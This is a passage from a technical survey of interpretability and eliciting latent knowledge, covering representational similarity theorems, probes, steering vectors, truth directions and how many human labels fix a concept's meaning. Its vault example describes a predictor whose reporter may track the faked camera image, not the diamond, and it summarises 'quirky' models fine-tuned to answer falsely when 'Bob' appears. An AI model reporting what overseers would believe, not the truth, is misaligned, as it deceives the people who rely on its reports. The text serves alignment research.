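Two separately trained models never have exactly the same predictions. Nelson and colleagues cited the proof by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, that similar predictions don't guarantee similar representations. The proof uses pairs of classifiers whose predictions come arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their last layers stay far from being linearly related.

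In a two-dimensional layer, the construction gives each label an output vector of length $\rho$, with the vectors pointing in different directions around a circle. The activations for each label cluster around its vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, so "truck" might sit next to "ship" in one model and next to "horse" in the other. As $\rho$ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the correct label. The neighbouring labels then get so little probability that their order hardly affects the divergence, though it still determines the shape of the representation.

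The table shows some values from a simulation. The mean canonical correlation is 1 if one representation is a linear map of the other, and 0 if no weighted sum of one representation's coordinates correlates with any weighted sum of the other's.

| Length of output vectors, $\rho$ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

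The order of a network's clusters can also change from one training run to the next. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained the same classifier of small images, with a two-dimensional last layer. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two runs had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a canonical correlation of only 0.55. Similar performance therefore doesn't guarantee matching representations. But the two runs' predictions were not close (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1), so this pair is not an example of the theorem.

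The same paper introduces a distance between predictions that does limit how much the representations can differ. It compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. For each label, it takes each model's log-probability relative to a reference label, divides by the standard deviation over inputs, and measures how much the difference between the two models varies. It repeats this with inputs and labels exchanged and keeps the largest result. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2n\epsilon$.

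For a two-dimensional layer, this guarantee is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.25, but the two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart. For a 768-dimensional layer, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.00065. In simulations with simple data, though, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the guarantee was uninformative.

A follow-up uses a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, which are the numbers $\eta(x)\cdot t(y)$ that go into the softmax. They shift the logits for each input so that they add up to zero, collect them in a vector $u(x)$, and define

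$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose two models agree on the most likely of three tokens but swap the probabilities of the other two. The divergence between the models shrinks as the swapped probabilities get smaller, while the distance between their logits depends on the ratio of the two swapped probabilities.

| Probabilities that the models swap | KL divergence | Logit distance |
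|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ | 0.0046 | 6.5 |
| $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$ | 0.0000069 | 9.8 |

A small logit distance guarantees a close linear match. If $\mu$ is the smallest of the $n$ variances of the logits along their principal axes, the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{n\mu}.$$

KL divergence can limit the logit distance too, but only if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum $\tau$, and then only weakly:

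$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000. Even at that value, a divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is below about 23,000.

Another theorem in the paper applies directly to probes. Suppose a linear probe reads a concept exactly from the first model. Write its weights as combinations of the token output vectors, and let $C$ be the matrix of coefficients. The best linear probe on the second model then has a KL divergence from the concept of at most

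$$\tfrac12\,\lVert C \rVert^2\, d_{\text{logit}}^2.$$

If the output vectors barely cover the direction in which a model stores a concept, the coefficients in $C$ have to be large and the theorem's guarantee is weak. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a fact that barely affects the predictions, such as a well-hidden theft.

To test this, Nielsen and colleagues used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions. The teachers classified bird pictures into 33 classes. Their training also made 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour, linearly readable from a ten-dimensional last layer. Some students learned to minimise the KL divergence from their teacher's predictions, and others to match its logits.

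| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The students trained to minimise KL divergence classified birds slightly better than their teachers but lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes, scoring close to the 0.03 or so expected from guessing. Part of the gap between them and the students trained to match logits may come from how well each objective trains, because the logit-matching students reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Even the logit-matching students lost at least 17 percentage points of attribute accuracy despite a correlation of 0.99, so a high average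 correlation can hide the loss of a particular concept.

Matching logits also has a drawback, because if a teacher's probabilities for unlikely labels are mostly noise, the student learns the noise. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on language models, where the number of tokens far exceeds the width of the layer and the theory should fit best.

### Reading a concept and writing it

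Researchers use directions to change a model as well as to read it. In activation steering, they add a vector to a layer's activations while the model runs, for instance to make its text more formal. Under a linear re-encoding $z' = Mz$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Mv$, while a probe's weights $w$ become $(M^{-1})^{\top}w$. The steering vector's effect on the probe's score, $w \cdot v$, stays the same, but the angle between two probes, or between two steering vectors, can change.

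The table shows this for the code $(2d+c,\; d+c)$. The cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line.

| | Code $(d,\; c)$ | Code $(2d+c,\; d+c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that read $d$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Weights that read $c$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(-1, 2)$ |
| Cosine between them | 0 | −0.95 |
| Vector that raises $d$ by 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| Vector that raises $c$ by 1 | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
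| Cosine between them | 0 | 0.95 |

Both models compute the same thing, but the directions for distance and discrepancy look unrelated in the first code and lie almost along the same line in the second. The cosine similarity between two concept directions therefore depends partly on the code.

The weights that read $c$ also work as a steering vector for $c$ in the first code, but not in the second. In the second code, the state $(7, 4)$ means $d = 3$ and $c = 1$. Adding $(1, 1)$ gives $(8, 5)$, which means $d = 3$ and $c = 2$, so only $c$ changes. Adding the probe's weights $(-1, 2)$ gives $(6, 6)$, which means $d = 0$ and $c = 6$. An engineer who used the probe as a steering vector to change only the camera discrepancy would also change the diamond's represented position, putting it back on its pedestal.

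One response is to choose a measure of angle that doesn't depend on the code. Lee and colleagues describe one such inner product, which Park and co-workers proposed for the last layer. Under this inner product, the reading and steering directions for a concept coincide, and concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. Later work weakened the evidence for the right angles, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016.

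Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that researchers often conflate: that a concept is linearly readable from a layer, and that the rest of the network uses it. An accurate probe supports only the first, as the spare units in Theiss and colleagues' networks showed. Supporting the second requires an intervention that produces the corresponding change in the output.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

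A successful intervention shows that a vector has an effect, but not that it is the only vector with that effect. Suppose later layers use only $c$, which they read from the code $(2d+c,\; d+c)$ with the weights $(-1, 2)$. The steering vectors $(1, 1)$, $(3, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ all raise $c$ by 1, so they have identical effects on the output. They change $d$ by 0, 1 and −1 respectively, but no one could tell from the output alone which of them leaves $d$ unchanged.

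Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for language models. If $J$ is the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each activation, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J v$. The null space of $J$ contains every vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$. For any such vector,

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

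so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

This is correct, but how widely it applies depends on the size of the null space. A language model's vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so $J$ can have full rank, in which case its null space contains only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice the logits respond strongly to far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions, but they did not measure this. $J$ also varies from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the logits for one prompt may change them for another.

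Their experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three traits: formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and an informal message. They then added a random perpendicular vector to this average and compared the text produced with and without the addition, scoring it mainly by counting words associated with the trait. The scores differed by an average of 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small.

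The random vector alone scored between 95.6% and 101.5% as high as the original. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence of a large family of equivalent vectors. But the ratio would also be near 100% if the text scored close to the maximum without any steering, and they acknowledge that their scores have such a ceiling. A random vector is unlikely to be a good formality vector, so the ceiling seems at least as plausible an explanation.

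Comparing the logits avoids relying on word counts. Adding the component left the steered models' most likely next token unchanged in 81% to 96% of cases. But it moved the logits 49% to 90% as much as replacing the whole steering vector with a random one, so the component was not in the null space. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the text comparison with other kinds of prompt, including emails and ethical dilemmas, the differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations and averaged 0.35. Many steering vectors seem to have roughly similar effects, but the experiments don't show that these vectors are interchangeable.

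Random vectors at right angles are also an odd way to test the theory, because whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the code. Membership of the null space carries over from one code to the other, since if $v_0$ has no effect in the first, $Mv_0$ has no effect in the second. A more direct test would estimate the null space over many prompts and draw the added vectors from it.

### Truth and negation

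Truth would be the most useful concept to read from a single direction when eliciting latent knowledge. Earlier studies found directions that separate true statements from false ones across several topics. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and gave the fullest results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

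The simplest training set contained statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. From layer 4 onwards, probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of this kind. Poulis and colleagues then tried the same probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, giving ranking scores close to 0 (guessing would give 0.5).

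A score near 0 means that the probe closely tracks some property, but with the wrong sign. That property may be whether the statement names the right country for the city.

| Statement | True? | Names the right country? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

The two columns match in the first two rows, which represent the training data, and are opposite in the last two. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation, like the right-hand column, with a general one that follows truth whether or not a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general one about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained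 more. Probes from those layers worked on negated statements. An earlier study had looked only at layer 12 and found both directions. Poulis and colleagues interpret this result as a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting feature of how it represents truth.

Some evidence suggests a general direction in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on the statements about cities, including negated statements and those that joined two facts with "and". When the prompt first asked the model whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0.

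The direction does not work for every kind of true or false statement. One set of statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these scored 0.82, but a probe trained on the same task with two cities scored only 0.57 on them. Probes trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on calculations with three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models themselves could answer these questions, so some of the failures may reflect missing knowledge. But the score of 0.82 shows that the activations did carry information about the five-city statements that the two-city probe missed.

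The prompt mattered too. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost at right angles to probes trained on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" In some layers, the plain-statement probes were also much less accurate when the prompt included that question. The drop in accuracy is the stronger evidence, because the angle depends partly on the code.

A change of basis cannot explain the failure on negated statements, since Poulis and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same layer of the same model. The probes also had correct labels, which searches for truth that rely on consistency alone do not have. Two linear directions fitted every label, and in the early layers the trained probes used the wrong one. Linear readability removes the encoding ambiguity that comes from linear maps, but not this reporter ambiguity.

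For statements about cities, the remedy is simple, because anyone can label a few sentences that contain "not". The vault has the same structure, with truth corresponding to $D$, naming the right country to $S$, and the absence of "not" to $R$, the camera being right. But people cannot reliably label the vault cases that would tell the directions for $D$ and $S$ apart.

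## How many human labels does it take to fix what a concept refers to?

The number depends on what the labels are for. If training has already separated the variables people care about, and labels are only needed to name them, 20 labelled examples can be enough. If training has mixed the variables together, labels of another kind can help separate them. But if two candidate meanings agree on every labelled case, as "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" do in the vault, no number of labels can distinguish them.

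### Labels that make variables identifiable

Independence alone is not enough to identify the latent variables of a nonlinear model, but observing one extra variable $u$ can make them identifiable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* introduced the idea in 2018, and in 2020 Khemakhem and co-workers applied it to variational autoencoders in a model called iVAE. The auxiliary variable $u$ might be the time of day, the laboratory that ran an experiment or the class of an image. The latent variables must be independent once we know $u$, and their distributions must change with $u$ in sufficiently varied ways.

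The vault gives a small example. Suppose the diamond's distance $d$ and the camera discrepancy $c$ are independent normal variables. On days when the vault is closed, both have variance 1, so nothing in the data distinguishes $(d, c)$ from the rotated code $(t_1, t_2)$. On open days visitors jostle the pedestal, which raises the variance of $d$ to 4 and leaves that of $c$ at 1. The rotated variables then have covariance

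$$\mathrm{Cov}(t_1, t_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d) - \mathrm{Var}(c)}{2} = 1.5,$$

which is a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who knows which days were open can therefore reject the rotated code. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would still be zero and knowing the day would not help.

The general argument compares the data under two values of $u$. When $x = f(z)$, the density of $x$ includes a term for how much $f$ stretches space, but that term does not depend on $u$, so it cancels in the difference:

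$$\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x \mid u_0) = \sum_i \big[\log p_i(z_i \mid u) - \log p_i(z_i \mid u_0)\big].$$

If each latent variable is normal given $u$, every bracket is a combination of $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ plus a constant. With $n$ latent variables there are $2n$ of these terms, so $2n$ values of $u$ besides the reference value $u_0$ give enough linear equations to determine the terms up to a linear map. One can also show that this map cannot mix different latent variables. The vault has two latent variables, so the analyst would need five kinds of day.

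These labels do not name any concept. If someone knows only what kind of day it was, they recover two separate variables but can't tell which one is the distance.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses class labels in the same role, without assuming normal distributions or any other particular form. In its example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Under some technical conditions, comparing the two classes separates whatever is unique to one class from everything the other class involves. This separates "shell" from the other three concepts, and "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell". Separating "predator" from "sleek body" would take another class that has one without the other. With enough varied classes, all the concepts that depend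 on class become identifiable up to their order and a separate distortion of each.

The concepts must still be independent given the class. Zheng and colleagues consider this assumption natural for "wings" and "feathers", which are related mainly because birds have both. It is less natural for the vault, where tampering and theft are probably still related even among plans of the same kind.

### Identifying only the wanted concepts

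An auditor who wants to know about the diamond doesn't need the other thousand variables in a predictor. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) ask what it takes to identify only a few chosen concepts. They treat a concept as a direction $a$ in some latent space, and its value for an observation with latent state $z$ is $\langle a, z\rangle$. They use one general dataset and several that someone has filtered by concept, for example by keeping only pictures of dark red objects. The filtering may be noisy.

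The filtered datasets take the place of the auxiliary variable. With normally distributed noise in the filtering, the log-odds that an observation came from a filtered dataset and not from the general one are

$$\sum_i \Big(-\tfrac12 M_i \langle a_i, z\rangle^2 + B_i \langle a_i, z\rangle\Big) + \text{constant},$$

where $M_i$ and $B_i$ are zero for any concept that the filter ignores. Only the wanted concepts appear in this expression, so the proof can identify their values, up to order, scale and a shift, without identifying anything else.

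Rajendran and colleagues prove that $n+2$ datasets are typically enough for $n$ concepts, whatever the size of the latent space. Five concepts would therefore typically take seven datasets, while the proof technique behind iVAE would need 11. Most methods that recover the whole latent space would need about 1,000 if it had 1,000 dimensions. In simulations with two to four concepts in spaces of up to eight dimensions, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones. The theorem assumes that each dataset is unlimited, so seven datasets could still require a great many filtering decisions.

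Another of its conditions, which matters more for eliciting latent knowledge, is that for every pair of concepts, some dataset must be filtered for one and not the other. To separate the diamond's presence from the picture on the camera, we would need to collect cases in which the diamond is present regardless of what the camera shows, but people who sort cases by watching the footage can only filter for the picture.

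### Matching learned variables to human concepts

Labels need to supply less information once training has produced well-separated variables. Locatello and colleagues had been unable to pick out well-disentangled image models without labels. In 2020 they trained more than 52,000 models and found that labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to pick them out.

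In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) worked out how many labels it takes to match learned variables to human concepts. They assume that the human concepts are the true variables, and that an earlier method has already recovered these variables, except that their order is unknown and each may be separately distorted. The remaining task is to find which learned variable $M_j$ belongs to which concept $C_i$. Ten variables can be matched to ten concepts in about 3.6 million ways.

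Their estimator fits one regression for each concept, using all the learned variables at once. Each variable enters through $p$ features $\varphi(M_j)$, such as the pieces of a flexible curve, and $\beta^j$ holds the $p$ coefficients for variable $j$. With $n$ labelled examples, a method called the Group Lasso minimises

$$\frac1n \sum_{\ell=1}^n \Big(C_i^{(\ell)} - \sum_j \varphi(M_j^{(\ell)})\cdot\beta^j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sqrt p\,\sum_j \lVert\beta^j\rVert.$$

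The penalty sums the lengths of the coefficient groups, which tends to push whole groups to zero and leave weight on only a few variables. The estimator then chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total length.

Their theorem limits the error in every coefficient group to some amount $E$. If the right variable's true coefficients have a length of more than $2E$, its estimate must be longer than $E$, while the estimates for the wrong variables are at most $E$. The longest group is then the right one. A sufficient number of labels is

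$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\big(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\big)}{E^2}, \qquad c = 1 + \frac{24}{7(a-1)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of getting any match wrong, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels. The number $a$, which must exceed 1, describes how weakly the learned variables are correlated. When $p = 1$, the correlation between any two of them must have an absolute value of at most $1/(14a)$.

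With ten variables of one feature each, a 5% chance of error, noise of 0.1 and a true coefficient of 1, $E = 0.5$. If $a = 2$, then $c \approx 4.43$, the large bracket is $1 + 6.5 + 42.4 = 49.9$, and the bound is about 2,505 labels. The bound depends strongly on the correlations but only weakly on the number of variables, since 1,000 variables would raise it only to about 4,475 labels.

| $a$ | Largest correlation allowed | Labels that suffice |
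|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 244 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 2,505 |
| 1.1 | 0.065 | about 159,000 |
| 1 or less | 0.071 (1/14) or more | no guarantee |

These limits apply to correlations within the labelled sample. Ten independent variables form 45 pairs, and in a random sample of 2,505 examples, at least one pair would very probably have a correlation above 0.036 by chance. A random sample would need about 8,000 examples to make that unlikely. The theorem treats the learned variables' values as given, so an engineer could instead choose examples to label that keep the correlations small.

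Fokkema and colleagues found that far fewer labels were usually enough. The table gives the share of variables that the linear version of their estimator matched wrongly, averaged over 50 random seeds. The simulated data come from ten causally related variables, and the images show 3D objects in varying positions and lighting. DMS-VAE and CITRIS-VAE, like iVAE, are methods for recovering latent variables.

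| Data and recovery method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows use the same kind of data and the same estimator, so most of the difference between 20 labels and several thousand comes from how well the earlier method had separated the variables.

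Even the right variable may also explain little of the variation in a concept. With 10,000 labels, the estimator matched every iVAE variable correctly on the simulated data, but the matched variables explained only 28% of the variance in the concepts. Using a small neural network for each match generally worked as well as the new estimator or better, but took about 100 times as much computing time and came with no guarantee.

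Engineers who control the training can use labels to choose where a concept is represented, instead of searching for it afterwards. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders on colours, with unit-length codes $\hat z$. For the few examples labelled "red", they added a penalty of $1 - \hat z \cdot v$, where $v$ is a direction chosen in advance. About 83 labels among 96,064 training examples were enough to put red in the intended place in all 60 training runs. Without the penalty, different runs can use different axes for red, so the method removes the encoding ambiguity for that one concept.

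Anchoring red to an axis did not reserve that axis for red. When Fraser and Wielopolski deleted the axis's weights, the model could no longer reproduce red or its opposite, cyan. To delete red alone, they had to add a further penalty that pushed all examples away from the axis. The models had only four or five latent dimensions, and the colour labels were unambiguous. In the vault example, anchoring the labelled cases of "the diamond is there" would put them on the chosen axis without settling whether the axis stood for the diamond or for its picture.

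### Concepts that go together

The diamond and its picture are far too strongly correlated for Fokkema and colleagues' theorem to apply. Suppose the diamond is present half the time and the camera is wrong in one case out of 1,000, equally often in each direction. The correlation between the diamond being present and the camera showing it is then 0.998, about 14 times the largest that the theorem allows.

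Matching is still possible when correlation is high. In experiments with artificial data, the estimator often worked at correlations well above the limit. But high correlation makes labels less informative. In ordinary regression on two variables with correlation $r$, the variance of each estimated coefficient is proportional to $1/(1-r^2)$. At $r = 0.998$ this factor is about 250, so an engineer needs about 250 times as many labels to get the same precision as with uncorrelated variables.

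When the correlation is exactly 1, as it is if all the labelled cases are free of tampering, the factor is infinite. The Group Lasso has no way to break the tie. Every reporter $wD + (1-w)S$ fits the labels, and its penalty is proportional to

$$|w| + |1-w| = 1 \quad \text{for every } w \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

The smallest-norm rule in the earlier example selected one reporter, but which one depended on the units. Here the estimator first puts all variables on the same scale, then ranks the direct translator, the human simulator and every blend of the two equally.

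Labelling more cases at random would eventually turn up a case of tampering. If the camera is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 2,505 has a 92% chance of including at least one such case. But labellers who judge by the footage will mislabel it, and their label will count as evidence for the human simulator.

### Learning concepts from labels on the final answer

People often label only a model's final answer and hope that training will produce the right intermediate concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this can fail, using networks that see two handwritten digits and learn only from their sum. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. A network that classifies every such pair as 8 and 2 gives the right sum without having learned to recognize the digits, which researchers call a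 reasoning shortcut.

Other sums can rule out a shortcut, so the ambiguity depends on which pairs appear in training. If the network reads both images in the same way, seeing each digit paired with itself is enough to rule out every shortcut. For example, two 7s add up to 14, so the network must read a 7 as 7. But if training includes only 1 with 9 and 2 with 8, a network that swaps 1s with 2s and 8s with 9s still gets every sum right. One labelled image of a 1 and one of a 2 would expose the error.

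In some tasks, no training set can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a four-by-four Sudoku puzzle uses four shapes in place of the numbers. A valid board stays valid if we exchange all its 1s and 3s, so we can't tell from labels of "valid" and "invalid" which shape stands for which number. All 24 ways of assigning the numbers to the shapes fit the labels. If someone tells us which numbers three of the shapes stand for, only one assignment remains.

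Galván-López and colleagues gave their network one labelled image of each digit and altered copies of it. The network compares a new image's internal code with the code for each labelled digit, and training combines this comparison with a list of the digit combinations that fit the known answer. In the addition task, each training pair had two even digits or two odd digits, while each test pair had one of each. Accuracy at reading digits was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the possible combinations without labelled images. On Sudoku boards, digit-reading accuracy was 99%, compared with 32% for the earlier method. The earlier method still classified 76% of the boards correctly, so its final answers made its concepts look more accurate than they were.

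One labelled image per digit achieves so much mostly because other 7s look like the labelled 7, at least after training. Resemblance misleads the owner of the diamond, because footage from a faked feed looks like footage from the labelled cases in which the diamond is safe. A labelled example could point to the right concept only if the comparison used internal variables that differ between the two cases, and finding those variables is the original problem.

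*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case in which a model must learn both the concepts and the rule that turns them into an answer. It describes a trained model by a function $\alpha$, which turns the true concepts into the learned ones, and a function $\beta$, which turns the learned concepts into an answer. The model has the intended meaning if $\alpha$ only reorders the concepts and renames their values, and $\beta$ undoes those changes before applying the right rule.

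The theorem reduces identification to counting the deterministic pairs of functions $(\alpha, \beta)$ that give the right answer on all the training cases but lack the intended meaning. If there are none, every model that fits perfectly has the intended meaning, including models whose concepts are uncertain. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that these concepts determine the answer, and that dividing probability among several concepts does not improve the model's predictions.

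The number of digit readers that fit the labels is often enormous. Suppose the labels record only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, and the rule for computing this from the digits is already known. A reader can replace each even digit with any even digit and each odd digit with any odd digit, and still give the right answer for every possible pair. There are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, such readers, and as many again that swap even and odd. Only one of all these readers identifies the digits correctly, and if the rule must also be learned, there are still more ways to go wrong.

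In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, models trained on full sums recovered the digits well, scoring 0.76 to 0.98 on answers and 0.80 to 0.99 on concepts, where 1 is perfect. Models trained on whether the sum was odd or even scored at least 0.90 on answers but at most 0.49 on concepts. Several standard remedies, such as requiring the model to reconstruct its input, hardly improved the concept scores.

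Concept labels helped, but even complete labels were not enough when the training cases were too narrow. In one test, the training data left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could then succeed on the training pairs by assigning 1 to odd digits and 0 to even digits, then subtracting the second value from the first. The table shows how one type of model performed on the missing pairs.

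| Concept labels | Examples of the right rule | Score on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.01 |
| None | All training cases | 0.01 |
| All training cases | None | 0.40 |
| All training cases | All training cases | 0.97 |

All four versions scored at least 0.97 on the kinds of pairs they had trained on.

The vault's predictor learns from footage much as these networks learn from sums, so accurate predictions do not show that its internal concepts are the intended ones.

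### Do the labelled cases vary enough?

Better coverage can make up for some mistakes in human judgment. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give exact conditions for learning what people value from their feedback when those people sometimes misunderstand what an AI system did. They describe each possible behaviour $\xi$ by a list of feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and what a person believes after seeing an observation $o$ by another list, $\epsilon(o)$. If the person's values give each feature a weight in $R$, the true value of a behaviour and the person's feedback are

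$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle.$$

If we know both lists of features, the feedback determines the value of every behaviour whenever each $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the beliefs $\epsilon(o)$. This condition is also necessary if nothing else restricts the weights $R$.

One of their examples is a code reviewer who considers four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer's weights for these are −5, −3, 1 and 2.

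| Code sample | What the reviewer believes it contains | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A | Syntax error 1, validity 1 | −1 |
| B | Simplicity 1, validity 1 | 3 |
| C | Syntax error 3, validity 2 | −5 |
| D | Validity 1 (the reviewer misses a vulnerability) | 2 |

The feedback fixes the last three weights but not the weight for vulnerabilities, because the reviewer never believes one is present. A learner could assign that weight any value, even a large positive one. If the learner wrongly assumes that the reviewer noticed the vulnerability in D, it will conclude that vulnerabilities have a weight of 0.

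Another sample, E, has the same features as D, but this time the reviewer spots the vulnerability and gives −3. A learner with the right model of the reviewer's beliefs recovers the weight of −5 exactly, despite the mistake about D. A learner that ignores the mistake has two conflicting scores for the same features, and the best compromise gives a weight of −2.5. The labelled cases can therefore contain human error, as long as people recognise each relevant feature in some of them and the learner knows what they believed in the rest.

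By the same algebra, labels fix a linear reporter's answer in a new case exactly when the new internal state is a weighted sum of the labelled ones. In the vault, the labelled states $(D, S)$ are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Every weighted sum of these has $D = S$, so the labels don't fix the reporter's answer for the state $(0,1)$, in which a thief has faked the feed.

Nobody has an exact list of a person's concepts, so Lang and Forré also ask when a richer set of features, such as the internal variables of a large AI model, can take its place. Write $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\epsilon$ for the richer model's description of behaviours and of the person's beliefs. A linear ontology translation is a single linear map $\Psi$ that turns the richer description of every behaviour into the human one. The richer model can stand in for the human one if the same map also translates the beliefs:

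$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi), \qquad \Psi(\hat\epsilon(o)) = \epsilon(o).$$

Engineers do not need to know $\Psi$. If such a map exists and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the richer model, any weights that fit the feedback in that model give the right value for every behaviour. However, feedback leaves at least as much ambiguity in a richer model as in the human one, and usually more. If the behaviours use all 4,096 dimensions of a layer and nothing restricts the weights, removing the ambiguity takes at least 4,096 observations with linearly independent beliefs.

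Lang and Forré propose this as a direction for experiments and have not tested it on a large model. The method still needs a direct translator. It needs one set of internal variables that describes what happened and another that describes what the person believes. An engineer who confused the two would train the system to value the appearance of a safe diamond.

### From easy questions to hard ones

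Experiments can test whether labels from easy cases carry over to harder ones. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models, fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations and tested them on prompts with "Bob", where the models' answers were often false. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in ranking scores between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% for questions harder than those in the probes' training set.

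This is encouraging evidence that a probe trained on labels for easy questions can find something close to truth, even when the model's output is false. But the experiment separates truth only from what the model is about to output, not from what a well-informed person would believe, so a probe that tracked that person's beliefs would have scored just as well.

Later results are more mixed. Probes trained on easy labelled cases failed some of the tests by Poulis and colleagues and by Canavan and colleagues. Whether a probe generalises from easy cases depends on which other variables agree with truth in those cases, and a high average over many tasks does not show which variables those are in a new task.

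### Could a narrow set of labels ever be enough?

According to a more general argument, nobody can build a trustworthy, automatic method of ontology identification from a narrow set of easy labels. The argument starts from the assumption that such a method exists. The method would take a predictor and human answers to a yes-or-no question on cases that people can judge perfectly. It would return a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and answers "yes" in at least one case outside those cases.

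The new "yes" must be correct, so developers can add that case to the labelled set, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and apply the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the remaining cases, the process can stop only when every case has a correct answer.

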